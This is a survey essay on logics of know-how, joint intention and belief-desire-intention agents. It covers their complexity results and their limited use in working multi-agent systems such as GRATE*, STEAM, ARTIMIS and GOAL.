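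Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, separates know-how from intention and from knowledge of facts. A cash machine may intend to pay a customer and be unable to, because it has run out of money or its rollers have jammed. Singh's formalisation of know-how uses the following pattern, where q is the goal:

for some action a, ⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ [a]q

An agent has a reliable way to reach a goal q if it can do an action a and q results however a turns out. A household robot that wants a warm room can turn on high heat, which works whatever anyone else does. Medium heat doesn't qualify, because it warms the room quickly only if nobody opens the window. But having a reliable way to reach a goal is not enough for knowing how to reach it. Dialling 10-20-30 may be a reliable way for Ann to open a lock even if she has no idea what the combination is, so a definition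 of know-how must also take account of what the agent knows.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is knowledge of facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1946 that it isn't. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is, a position called intellectualism. On their view, Ann knows how to open the safe if there is some way of opening it that she knows to be a way for her to open it. Moore's analysis has the same form.

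Many opponents of intellectualism treat know-how as a kind of ability. In *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015), Yanjing Wang points out two difficulties for this view. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, but can't play now. And someone who bought the winning lottery ticket was able to win, but didn't know how to, because nothing guaranteed the result.

### One plan that always works

Wang deals with both cases by making know-how conditional and requiring a guarantee. Kh(p, q) means that the agent knows how to reach q given p. It is true if there is a single sequence of actions such that, from every state where p is true:

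- the agent can always carry the sequence through to the end, however the earlier steps turn out;
- the sequence always ends in a state where q is true.

The pianist knows how to play given a healthy arm, and the lottery player has no plan that always wins. In one of Wang's examples, you know that you are at one of several marked places on a floor, but not which. Moving right and then up takes you to safety from any of them. Moving up alone, or right twice, works from only some of them.

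The same sequence of actions has to work from every p-state. Suppose a symptom has two possible causes, and each needs its own treatment. A doctor who knows both treatments but not the cause knows how to cure the patient given the symptom and either cause, but not given the symptom alone.

Wang's definition draws on both sides of the philosophical dispute. It contains no operator for knowing facts, which fits the ability view, but the model represents the actions that the agent *knows* it has. The truth of Kh(p, q) doesn't depend on the agent's present state, so a cook who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake given sugar. KARO's Can, by contrast, requires the agent to know that it has the opportunity now.

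Wang's most important axiom chains two pieces of know-how together:

Kh(p, r) ∧ Kh(r, q) → Kh(p, q)

If one plan always leads from p to r, and another always leads from r to q, the agent can get from p to q by carrying out the first and then the second. The first plan must end with every condition that the second requires in place. Suppose Ann knows how to get from the depot to the station hall, and how to load a parcel when she is in the hall and the train is at platform 1. This isn't enough for her to know how to load the parcel starting from the depot, because getting to the hall doesn't guarantee that the train is at platform 1.

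Another axiom states that Kh(p, q) is true if q is true in every p-state, because the empty plan, doing nothing, works. Two more axioms express that know-how doesn't depend on the present state, so Kh(p, q) is true in every state of a model or in none. The remaining axioms concern "in every state", which Wang defines using know-how. Kh(¬p, ⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction, means that p is true in every state. No plan can end in a contradiction, so the formula is true only if there are no ¬p-states to start from.

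These axioms are complete, and they show how facts can contribute to know-how. For example, if every train to the coast leaves from platform 1, and Ann knows how to load a parcel onto any train at platform 1, then she knows how to load one onto a train to the coast. Knowing how to reach each of two goals doesn't imply knowing how to reach both together, and the same is true of a single agent's powers in Coalition Logic.

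Wang acknowledges two awkward consequences of this definition. One is that I know how to digest my lunch, because the empty plan, doing nothing, achieves it. We can exclude such cases by requiring that some p-state is not already a q-state, much as deliberative STIT excludes results that were settled anyway. The other, which is harder to avoid, is that an agent knows how to reach a goal whenever a working plan can be built from actions it knows, even if it has never thought of that plan, so someone who knows the moves available in a puzzle already counts as knowing how to solve it.

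### Reading the departure board first

A fixed sequence of actions can't vary with what the agent observes. Suppose the departure board in the station hall works, but Ann hasn't read it yet, and the train could be at platform 1 or platform 2. "Read the board, then go to platform 1" could send her to the wrong platform, and so could the same sequence with platform 2. So on Wang's definition, given only that she is in the hall, she doesn't know how to load the parcel, even though she could read the board and go to the platform it shows.

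Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Knowing How*, let plans branch. Their strategies are uniform, so Ann does the same thing in states that she can't tell apart. A strategy may also prescribe no action in some situations, and there the plan stops. Kh q now means that the agent has a strategy that always stops after finitely many steps, and that when it stops, q is true in every state the agent can't rule out. Ann has one:

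- While she doesn't know the platform, she reads the board.
- If the board shows platform 1, she goes there.
- If it shows platform 2, she goes there.
- Once the parcel is on the train, she stops.

In Fervari and colleagues' own example, a doctor tests a patient for an allergy, then operates if the patient has it and prescribes pills otherwise. Without a test, the doctor would know that some treatment works but wouldn't know how to cure the patient. This definition is closer to intellectualism, because it requires a particular strategy that the agent knows will succeed. The logic also has the usual operator Know, so it can express how the two kinds of knowledge interact:

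| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Know q → Kh q | An agent that knows q is already true knows how to achieve it, by doing nothing |
| Kh q → Know Kh q | An agent that knows how to reach q knows that it knows how |
| Kh q → Kh Know q | An agent that knows how to reach q knows how to reach a state where it knows q |
| Kh Kh q → Kh q | An agent that knows how to get into a position where it knows how to reach q already knows how to reach q |

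The last axiom is the counterpart of Wang's chaining axiom and matches Moore's point about the slip of paper. It is harder to prove for branching plans, because two strategies that each work alone can fail when combined. Suppose one of Ann's strategies takes her from the ticket office to the café and then to the platform, and another takes her from the café to the ticket office and then to the platform. If she combined the first step of each, she would walk back and forth between the ticket office and the café forever. The proof avoids this by ordering the strategies and using a later one only where the earlier ones give no instructions.

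Fervari and colleagues also describe cases that their axioms don't fit. I may know how to get drunk, but if drunk people don't realise that they are drunk, I don't know how to reach a state where I *know* I am drunk. If I know of an excellent swimming course, I know how to get into a position where I know how to swim, but it doesn't follow that I know how to swim today. The swimming example suggests that we call two different things know-how. One is knowing how to reach a goal by first learning new skills, as when I take the course so that I can swim across a river by next summer. The other is knowing how to reach it with the skills I have now, which is what I need if I have just fallen in.

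### Plans that the agent cannot tell apart

In the logics above, Ann is uncertain about the state of the world or the effects of her actions. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023) adds uncertainty about plans. An agent may be unaware of a plan that would work, or may be unable to distinguish it from one that wouldn't.

Suppose the guard accepts parcels only if Ann stamps the form before attaching it, but she thinks the order doesn't matter. She therefore treats "stamp, then attach" and "attach, then stamp" as the same plan. She may happen to do them in the right order, but she doesn't know how to get the parcel accepted. In this logic, she knows how only if *every* plan in some group of plans that she can't tell apart would work. *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent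 can then learn how by becoming less uncertain about which plans are the same. When someone tells Ann that the order matters, her group of two plans splits, and she knows how.

This helps with the puzzle, since an agent no longer knows how to solve it just because a solution exists. It also makes the chaining axiom fail, because Ann can be aware of a plan from the depot to the hall and of another from the hall to the train without considering the two in succession. That seems realistic for people, but a designer who wants a robot to combine what it knows would have to add chaining as a further condition.

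### What a group knows how to do

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, study what coalitions know how to achieve in one step, whatever everyone else does. Members pool their information. In one example, three agents vote left or right and the majority decides. In the actual state, the agents win if the majority votes right. The first and second agents can't rule out a state where they would have to vote left to win, so they know that they could win together but not how. The second and third can't rule out a different state, but voting right wins there too, so they know how to win.

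Their central axiom, cooperation, comes from Coalition Logic. Under this axiom, if two coalitions with no members in common each know how to achieve a goal, then together they know how to achieve both. Know-how can't be chained across steps, because each operator covers exactly one step. Ann may know how to get from the depot to the hall in one step, and how to load the parcel from there in one more, but she can't load it in a single step from the depot.

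In *Distributed Knowing How*, Liu and Wang (2025) combine pooled information with multi-step plans. They distinguish actions that only the group can perform, such as two people moving a heavy couch around a corner, from those it can perform because its members can. If one mathematician can prove a lemma and another can prove a theorem from that lemma, the pair knows how to prove the theorem. Members can also act at the same time. Suppose a patient has two illnesses, and each of two doctors is sure of one illness but not the other. If the right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient has the other, neither doctor knows how to treat either illness. If they pool what they know, they know how to cure both by treating the patient together.

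In this logic, chaining is valid again, but cooperation isn't. Ann may know how to get a door open and Ben how to get it closed, but together they can't make it both open and closed. Naumov and Tao exclude this case, because on their definition Ann's action has to work whatever Ben does at the same moment. Cooperation can also fail when plans differ in length. If Ann's plan finishes after one step and Ben's after three, her result may no longer hold when he is done.

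### The link to automated planning

Wang took the idea behind Kh(p, q) from conformant planning, where a program searches for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches a goal from every possible starting state, without observing anything along the way. Kh(p, q) is true exactly when the planning problem from p to q has a solution. Fervari and colleagues' operator corresponds to contingent planning, where later actions can depend on observations.

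Logic lets planners state goals about knowledge. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016) gives an example where the agent should come to know p without coming to know q. Two plans establish p, but only one leaves q unknown. The goal can also be know-how, such as getting into a position where one knows how to do something else. In *Knowing How to Plan*, Li and Wang (2021) use model checking to solve such problems. They also report that a common core of principles holds for many notions of a plan.

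Plans can branch on what the agent knows instead of on what it has just seen. For example, the instruction "if you know that the train is at platform 1, go there" applies whether Ann learned this from the board, a guard or a process of elimination. According to *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2013), these knowledge-based programs can express the same plans as standard programs, but can be exponentially shorter. The drawback is that the agent has to work out what it knows while acting, before it can choose a branch.

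### Why checking can be harder than satisfying

For Wang's logic, model checking is probably harder than satisfiability, the reverse of the usual case. Model checking was already known to be PSPACE-complete when Areces, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete*, improved the earlier upper bound for satisfiability by proving it NP-complete.

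To check Kh(p, q) in a given model, an algorithm has to search for a plan. As with perfect recall, it must track the set of states that the agent might be in, and there can be exponentially many such sets. To satisfy a formula, we can design the model ourselves. For each piece of know-how that the formula requires, we simply add one action that leads from every p-state to every q-state. It is then enough to check that:

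- whenever Kh(p, q) must be true, there is a q-state or there are no p-states;
- whenever Kh(p, q) must be false, some p-state isn't already a q-state;
- no chain of required know-how supplies know-how that the formula denies.

The last condition excludes a formula that requires Kh(p, r) and Kh(r, q) to be true but Kh(p, q) to be false. None of these checks involves searching for a plan. The result suggests that the axioms describe how pieces of know-how fit together, but give very little information about how hard it is to find a plan.

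| What the agent needs | Does know-how chain? | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | yes | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| A group of indistinguishable fixed plans that all work | not in general | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| A plan that branches on what the agent knows | yes | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |

When plans are hard to tell apart, model checking is easier because the model already specifies which groups of plans the agent considers. For branching plans, an algorithm can work backwards from the goal. If the agent can't tell certain states apart, the algorithm adds them only if one action works in all of them.

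For ATL with partial information, this method missed some strategies, such as entering the station from the east and turning left in a corridor that looks like the western one. Here the method is correct because the definition is stricter and requires the plan to work, at every step, from all the states that Ann can't tell apart, including ones that her earlier actions have ruled out. So she doesn't know how to reach the platform by this route unless the model also records that she remembers which entrance she used.

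*The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is $\Delta^p_2$-Complete* (Wang and de Haan, 2026) extends the method to Liu and Wang's groups. Finding a suitable action becomes the hard part, because the number of ways to combine the members' actions can grow exponentially with the size of the group. The problem is $\Delta^p_2$-complete, as is model checking for ATL with partial information and no memory.

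### Skill without a guarantee

All these definitions require a plan that never fails, which is more than we usually ask of people. A surgeon whose operation succeeds 95% of the time knows how to perform it. *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 23* (Pacuit, 2011) lists possible conditions for know-how from the philosopher Jeremy Fantl, including that the agent would succeed if it tried in a suitable context. The surgeon comes much closer to meeting that condition than to having a plan that never fails.

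We could instead require success with a probability of at least 90%, but then chaining would fail, because two independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed only 81% of the time. Trying again doesn't help under the existing definitions. If a stiff lock opens on nine attempts out of ten, someone who keeps trying will almost certainly open it. But every attempt could fail, so the plan isn't guaranteed to stop, and Fervari and colleagues' definition doesn't count it as know-how.

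A cyclist may know how to stay upright without being able to explain it. The formulas allow for this, since they only require that a suitable plan exists, and Stanley and Williamson also accept that someone can know a way of doing something that they can't describe. But the model has to contain the plan as a series of separate actions. If a designer makes "ride the bicycle" a single basic action, the cyclist knows how to reach the station, but the logic assumes the skill, as KARO assumes abilities.

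*Beyond knowing that* (2016) explicitly restricts its account to knowing how to reach a goal, such as baking a cake or proving a theorem, and leaves out knowing how to behave at the dinner table. Good table manners have no final state at which a plan could stop. They depend on how a guest behaves during dinner, so reaching the end of the meal is not enough to show them.

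## Where were these logics used in working systems?

Some of the strongest practical uses of these logics are in teamwork, where it isn't enough for each agent to have its own persistent goal. Suppose Ann and Ben both have the persistent goal that the parcel reach the station, and Ben finds that the bridge has broken for good. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, he can drop the goal. Ann still thinks she can get across, so she has to keep it, and the definition doesn't require Ben to tell her about the bridge.

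### Goals that a team shares

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) discusses the same gap using a convoy. One driver leads another who doesn't know the way home, and each intends to do their part as long as the other does. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way either, he can speed off. The arrangement can fail even if both drivers are considerate. When the second driver pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may drive on because he thinks the second driver now knows the way.

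The problem remains if we treat the team as a single agent and replace belief with mutual belief, which is like common knowledge except that it can be false. A team with a joint persistent goal would then keep it until its members mutually believed that they had achieved it or never would. But when Ben alone learns that the bridge has broken, he has to drop the goal, because agents can't have goals they believe impossible. The team has then lost its goal before reaching the required mutual belief, so by this definition it never had a joint persistent goal.

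Levesque, Cohen and Nunes therefore ask less of each member. An agent has a *weak goal* that p in any of three cases:

- It doesn't believe p, and has the goal that p come true.
- It believes p, and has the goal of making this a mutual belief.
- It believes that p will never be true, and has the goal of making this a mutual belief.

Ann and Ben have a joint persistent goal that p if they mutually believe that p is false and that they both want it to come true. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it no longer holds.

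Each of them therefore also has an individual persistent goal that p. When Ben discovers that the bridge has broken, he replaces the goal of delivering the parcel with a persistent goal of making the failure mutually believed, which normally means telling Ann. Until he tells her, she has to keep trying, even if she suspects that he has given up. Levesque and colleagues consider this reasonable because she can rely on him to tell her if she is wasting her time.

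If the customer cancels and only Ben hears about it, none of the definition's three cases gives him the goal of telling Ann, and he has to keep working towards a delivery nobody wants until she finds out too. A later version, which the computer scientist Milind Tambe used in the helicopter simulations described below, adds the missing case.

### Finding faults in an electricity network

Nicholas Jennings built a related definition into GRATE\*, a system for coordinating diagnostic programs. The test case came from an electricity company in northern Spain. One program monitors messages from the network for signs of a fault, a second identifies the faulty equipment, and a third works out which area has lost power. If the first program finds that a fault was only momentary, the other two are working on a problem that no longer exists.

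An earlier version, GRATE, had no theory of teamwork. Jennings (1992) reports in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* that GRATE's agents kept working on goals that another agent knew were obsolete and waited for the results of tasks that others had abandoned.

GRATE\* adopted the joint persistent goal and added a commitment to an agreed plan. Agents can give up the plan while keeping the goal, for example if one of the actions has become impossible. An agent that finds a reason to give up either one must suspend its own part, tell the others why, and propose a remedy if it has one.

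The programs follow if-then rules and don't prove theorems about belief and intention. Checking consistency is also much simpler, since two intentions conflict only if their scheduled times overlap. In one of Jennings's examples, an agent plans one task from time 19 to 29 and another from 38 to 44. A more important task then arrives for times 20 to 35. The agent moves the first task to 36–46, which pushes the start of the second back to 47. Overlap is easy to compute, but two tasks that undo each other's effects would count as consistent as long as they ran at different times.

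In *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, Jennings and Mamdani (1999) used simulations to compare three ways of organising agents. They varied the chance that a joint task would become pointless or unworkable, and measured how many processing cycles each agent wasted before it stopped. They averaged the results over three agents and 100 runs.

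| Organisation | Do the agents agree on a joint plan? | What do they tell one another? | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | yes | that the joint task has failed, and why | least |
| Implicit | no | information they expect others to find useful | more |
| Selfish | yes | nothing about the failure | most |

The comparison between responsible and selfish agents is the most informative, because both kinds form teams and plans in the same way. The difference in waste therefore comes from the duty to tell partners, the part of the definition that individual persistent goals lack. However, the framework already lists every kind of failure simulated as a reason for giving up, so the experiment doesn't test how the agents would cope with a failure their rules didn't anticipate.

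Responsible agents also took longer to start because they negotiated a new team and plan for every task. Slow messages delayed them more than they delayed the implicit group. Limiting the responsible agents' processing power made surprisingly little difference unless the limit was severe.

### Helicopter pilots

Tambe applied joint intentions to larger teams, starting with simulated helicopter pilots for military training. The programmers had first written separate coordination instructions for each situation. This worked for two or three pilots, but as the missions grew, the teams failed in unexpected ways. In one run, the commander ended a battle and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

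Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, a system that replaces these instructions with general rules about teamwork. Before a team activity begins, the leader proposes it and the others confirm. A pilot who learns that the activity has succeeded, become impossible or lost its purpose must make this a shared belief before ending the activity, so the commander can no longer leave without telling the company that the battle is over.

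The pilots may jointly intend to complete the mission but pursue it in incompatible ways. STEAM therefore also requires joint intentions for the steps that the team carries out together, drawing on SharedPlans, a theory of collaboration by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus. STEAM also records how each step depends on team members' roles. If scouting requires a scout and a waiting company, and nobody has the scout's role, the agents infer that the step can't succeed and look for a substitute.

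Telling everyone everything would overload the team. STEAM sends a message about the end of an activity only if

chance that the others don't already know × cost of miscoordination > cost of the message

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the other pilots haven't noticed an enemy tank, the penalty for miscoordination is 50, and the penalty for sending a message is 2. The expected loss from silence is 5, so the pilot should report the tank. If the pilot has passed a landmark in clear weather, and the penalty for miscoordination is only 10, the expected loss is 1 and silence is better. The program uses only rough values such as "low", "medium" and "high".

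Tambe argues that agents can stay silent and still respect the theory, which requires mutual belief, not messages. That is a good defence when everyone can see the landmark. But the rule also permits silence when the others probably don't know and little depends on it, and then the team may never reach mutual belief. In such cases STEAM weakens the duty to tell partners, using costs that Cohen and Levesque's logic doesn't contain.

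Tambe compared this "balanced" policy with "cautious" pilots, who always communicated, and "reckless" ones, who communicated only when the stakes were high. In an attack mission with four pilots, the balanced and cautious teams succeeded under all six sets of conditions, but the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team, and with more than six pilots it could no longer run in real time on the computer Tambe used. In a transport mission, reckless pilots managed with one or two messages, but performed badly when some helicopters arrived late at the meeting point.

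STEAM's rules also carried over from one task to another:

| Task | Largest team | Rules per agent | Of these, general teamwork rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter attack | 8 | 1,575 | 283 |
| Helicopter transport | 16 | 1,333 | 283 |
| Simulated football | 11 | 454 | 110 |

The transport pilots needed no new rules for coordination or communication. The football players reused only 38% of the general rules, partly because they had trouble recognising what their teammates were doing.

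The helicopter teams took part in about ten large exercises, and expert pilots evaluated them favourably. The message counts mainly test the rule for deciding whether a message is worth sending. Better evidence for joint intentions comes from a list of nine earlier failures. STEAM addressed all nine, although in two cases the company merely flew home instead of waiting forever. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logic, because STEAM also explicitly represented which activities belonged to the team. Still, the programmers could use the theory to work out when agents needed to communicate, which they had previously had to discover one failure at a time.

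### Conversations and messages

At France Télécom, David Sadek's group used a logic of belief and intention to design ARTIMIS, a system for conversations with customers. Sadek's *Design Considerations on Dialogue Systems* starts from the observation that a helpful answer often goes beyond the question. If a traveller asks when the next train to Paris leaves, a clerk may add the platform number. If someone asks when the flight from Montreal to Tucson stops in Chicago, and there is no such flight, the answer should correct the mistake.

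Sadek argues that the abilities needed to give different kinds of helpful answers depend on one another, and should come from the same underlying reasoning rather than a separate rule for each kind. The system treats an utterance as an action that changes what the listener believes or intends, and works out which action would help. Here the logic is part of the design as well as a source of vocabulary. In the abstract of their US patent, *Model and method for using an interactive rational agent* (2008), Bretier, Panaget and Sadek include formal specification in the process for building such an agent.

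The same work shaped a standard for messages between programs. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wanted agents from different developers to be able to interpret one another's messages. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget submitted ARTIMIS's message language, ARCOL, and a logical language for defining what its messages mean. According to Sadek's *Artimis Rational Dialogue Agent Technology* (2005), the standard's formalism and semantics come from ARCOL.

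FIPA defines messages by the sender's mental state and the effect the sender wants. Roughly, Ben's program may *inform* Ann's program that the bridge is open only if it believes this and doesn't believe that Ann's program already has a view on whether the bridge is open. The intended effect is that Ann's program comes to believe it too.

Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge objected in the late 1990s that nobody can check whether a program follows a rule requiring it to be sincere. Suppose Ben's program tells Ann's program that the bridge is open when it is closed. Ben's program breaks the rule if it lied but not if it made an honest mistake, and Ann's program receives the same message either way. Even someone who can read Ben's code needs a way to decide which of its internal states count as beliefs. Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. By sending the message,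 Ben's program would commit itself to the bridge being open, and others could look at the bridge to check whether it is.

The objection is much more damaging to the standard than to ARTIMIS. A company can design its own program around an explicit representation of belief, but a standard has to work between companies that don't trust one another. A developer can label a message "inform" even if the program has nothing that corresponds to a belief, and the message then uses the logic's vocabulary without its meaning.

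Philip Cohen has continued to build dialogue systems on the original ideas. Eva, which he and Lucian Galescu described in 2023, infers what a user is trying to do, looks for obstacles and plans utterances to help. It follows the principles of persistent goals, including the conditions for giving them up. Because every utterance belongs to a plan, Eva can explain why it asked a question or made an offer.

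### Programming languages for agents

The Utrecht group that developed KARO also helped design 3APL, a language in which programmers write an agent's beliefs, goals and plans, and rules for revising the plans. KARO and 3APL share ideas about what an agent consists of, but a 3APL program runs by applying its rules, not by evaluating KARO formulas.

GOAL, a later language from some of the same researchers, is more closely connected to the logics. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, uses a commitment strategy to define how GOAL programs run. Suppose Ann's program has the goal s, "the parcel is at the station", and a rule for driving when the bridge is open. After a successful drive, the program adds s to its beliefs, and GOAL automatically removes s from its goals. By default, a GOAL agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved it, as Rao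 and Georgeff's blindly committed agent does. The paper also gives rules for proving properties of GOAL programs and uses them to prove an example program correct.

In 2008 Hindriks and van der Hoek showed that the proof system for the agent programming language GOAL can be embedded in Cohen and Levesque's logic, so part of that logic can be used to prove what GOAL agents will do. The result also helped them extend the language to cover goals about how things unfold over time, such as keeping a parcel dry until it reaches the station.

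Meyer and colleagues point out that persistence is the exception. GOAL keeps goals by default, but a programmer can write an instruction to drop one for any reason. An agent's current beliefs and goals don't determine whether it will keep a goal, because that also depends on the rest of its program.

### Checking a protocol

Model checkers use these logics most directly, because they evaluate the formulas themselves. MCMAS, developed at Imperial College London, accepts formulas about time, knowledge and what groups of agents can guarantee. One of its standard test cases is David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol, which lets a group find out whether one of its members did something without revealing who.

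Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol learn after dinner that either one of them or their employer has already paid the bill. Each pair tosses a coin that the third person can't see, so everyone sees two coins. Each person then announces whether those two coins landed on the same side or different sides, but if one of them paid, that person announces the opposite.

If the employer paid, the number of "different" announcements is even, and if one of the three paid, it is odd. Now suppose Carol paid. Ann learns that it was Ben or Carol, but she can't tell which, because she can't see the coin they share. If that coin had landed the other way and Ben had paid, she would have heard exactly the same announcements. After the announcements, this formula should therefore be true whenever Carol paid:

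Know_Ann(Ben paid ∨ Carol paid) ∧ ¬Know_Ann(Carol paid)

With three people, the coins can land in eight ways and there are four possible payers, which gives 32 starting situations. With twenty people around a table, each sharing one coin with each neighbour, there are about 22 million. MCMAS can handle large models because it represents sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing every state.

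A strategic formula can express whether Ann is able to sabotage the protocol. If Ben and Carol have to follow the rules, she can guarantee a misleading result by announcing the opposite of what the protocol requires. Her strategy is uniform, since it depends only on the coins she sees and whether she paid. But if Ben can lie too, he can cancel her lie by lying, so ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩F misled is false.

The result of the check therefore depends on which actions the designer includes in the model. If Ben could whisper to Ann how the coin he shares with Carol landed, Ann could work out whether Carol paid, but a model that leaves out whispering would still pass the check.

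## Why did practice take so little from them?

*BDI logics for BDI architectures* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the formal and practical work inspired by Bratman developed separately and that neither enriched the other. It also finds no logic of intention that researchers agree on, and few attempts to connect intention with planning. Rao and Georgeff had made much the same complaint in 1995, describing theories and implementations that proceeded in parallel "with little or no connection between them".

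Practice took more from these logics than the section title implies. Jennings's diagnostic programs and Tambe's simulated pilots followed rules drawn from a logic of joint intention, and GOAL's designers used a commitment strategy to define how its programs run. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020) report that new semantics led to new language features and the reverse. Some of the semantics they survey is operational, though, meaning that it describes how a program runs step by step and doesn't use possible worlds. Few working agents evaluate or prove formulas containing Bel, Goal and Intend, and few developers use such formulas to check a finished agent.

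### A defence from 1995

Rao and Georgeff were answering two criticisms. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that a program needs all three of beliefs, desires and intentions. Many system builders saw little practical use for logics that had no complete set of axioms and were too slow to compute with.

Their answer to the first criticism starts from tasks such as air traffic control. A program doing such a task can sense only part of its surroundings at a time, so it must store what it has observed. It must also record what it is trying to achieve. Finally, it must store its current choice, so that it can reconsider from time to time rather than constantly, like the cautious agents in Tileworld, or never. This is a good argument for having three data structures, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a modal logic to describe them.

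To answer the second criticism, they describe a program that repeats this cycle:

1. Read the latest events and generate options.
2. Choose some of the options and add them to the intentions.
3. Carry out an action if an intention calls for one now.
4. Take in any new events.
5. Drop goals and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

The last step turns single-minded commitment into an instruction. But Rao and Georgeff admit that this version isn't practical, because it works with logically closed sets of beliefs, desires and intentions and needs proof procedures that aren't computable. They therefore simplify it:

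| | In the logic | In the simplified program |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Any formula, including "or", "if" and claims about the future | Simple facts about the present, such as "the bridge is open" |
| Options | Branches in each belief world | Plans that a programmer has written in advance, each with a trigger, a precondition and a list of steps |
| Intentions | A set of possible worlds | Stacks of plans that the program is carrying out |

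The simplified program can't store an "or", so it can't represent Ann's belief that the train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2. The result is worse in many later languages, where, as de Silva and colleagues explain, a program implicitly treats anything missing from its store as false. If neither platform is in the store, the program infers that the train leaves from neither.

Builders did gain from the approach. When plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air combat simulation, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. But that gain came from a convenient way of writing plans rather than from proofs about intentions.

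### Where in the program are the beliefs?

Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency grounded if we can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. Wooldridge argues that without such an interpretation, we can't claim that the theory expresses properties of real systems. The logics of intention mostly fail this test. In these logics, whether Ann's delivery program intends s depends on an accessibility relation, which picks out the worlds the program considers possible or aims at. An ordinary program contains variables and instructions, but no list of such worlds.

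In 2003, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge distinguished three uses for a logic of agents, which were specifying a system, executing the specification and verifying the result. The missing belief and intention relations cause trouble in all three. A developer can specify that the program must drop its intention once it believes the bridge has closed for good, but can't tell whether a given program complies. A computer can execute a purely temporal specification by choosing what happens next so that the formulas come true, but the logic doesn't specify which variables to change to make Bel p true. A model checker needs a complete model to verify the program. The code determines the possible courses of events, but someone has to add the belief and intention relations by hand, and the result depends on what they add.

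Logicians solved this problem for knowledge with interpreted systems. Each agent has a local state, which consists of the values of its variables, and a global state combines all the local states with the state of the environment. An agent knows p at a global state if p is true at every reachable global state where the agent's local state is the same. Suppose a station robot has one variable, which records the platform shown on the departure board. If the board is always right, then the train is at platform 1 in every reachable state where the variable is 1, so a robot with that value knows that the train is at platform 1. The code and the behaviour of the station determine which worlds the robot considers possible, so nobody has to choose them. Model checkers such as MCMAS use this definition.

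The same method doesn't give us belief. If the board is sometimes out of date, the variable can be 1 while the train is at platform 2. The robot then doesn't know p1, but it doesn't falsely believe p1 either, because the actual state is always among those it can't rule out. To allow for false beliefs, we would also have to specify which of these states the robot treats as normal.

Intention is harder still, because an interpreted system contains every run the program might produce but doesn't distinguish what the program aims at from what merely happens. If every run that delivers the parcel also burns petrol, the runs are the same whether the program's purpose is to deliver parcels or to burn petrol. And if the program is so bad that it never delivers anything, no set of its runs can represent what it was trying to do.

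One solution is to have the program store its attitudes as formulas. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent a belief base, which is a list of formulas, and computes the accessibility relations from it. The agent considers a state possible if everything on its list is true there. It finds a state attractive if its list contains "if p, then something good happens to me" for some p that is true there. It is "completely attracted" to p if every state where p is true is attractive.

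Under this definition, if I expect something good only from the operation, I am completely attracted to the operation but not to the day in hospital, since I could spend a day there without having the operation. But I am also completely attracted to having the operation and waking up with the wrong leg in plaster, because every such state includes the operation. The logic has a separate operator for repulsion, so I can also be repelled by this outcome.

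The framework has no operator for intention, and nothing on the list records which of several conflicting desires the agent has settled on. A designer could add a store of adopted goals, as in GOAL, but this would ground intention only for programs written that way. In many agent languages, a goal is just the name of a routine to run. De Silva and colleagues say that such a goal generally doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Ann's program might therefore keep running its delivery routine after learning that someone else had delivered the parcel.

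### Agents that believe every consequence

Agents in these logics are logically omniscient, which means they believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose Ann's program stores the sizes of sixty parcels and the capacity of her vans. If the parcels fit into three vans, that follows from the stored facts, so in the logic the program already believes it, even though it may need a long search to find out. Under a specification that the program must not order a fourth van when it believes three are enough, it would then be at fault for ordering a fourth van before the search had finished.

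Belief bases offer a remedy. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) separates explicit beliefs, which are listed in the agent's belief base, from implicit beliefs, which are true in every world compatible with that base. The specification can then be restricted to cases where "three vans are enough" is an explicit belief. But explicit beliefs depend on wording, as the lists of selected goals in KARO do.

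Omniscience is a serious objection to the logics as descriptions of how agents reason, but it explains little about why they have been used so little to check programs. The logic of knowledge has the same fault, yet developers built model checkers for it. A person checking the station robot only needs to know which facts its variable guarantees, whether or not the robot can derive them. This comparison suggests that grounding matters more, since knowledge has a grounded definition and intention doesn't.

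### How much does cost explain?

Computing time was probably not the main obstacle. Testing satisfiability in Rao and Georgeff's logic takes a lot of computation, but by 1993 they had a polynomial-time algorithm for checking finite models, and developers still didn't start using model checking. The algorithm takes the belief, desire and intention relations as input, so someone had to supply them first, and nobody could derive them from a program.

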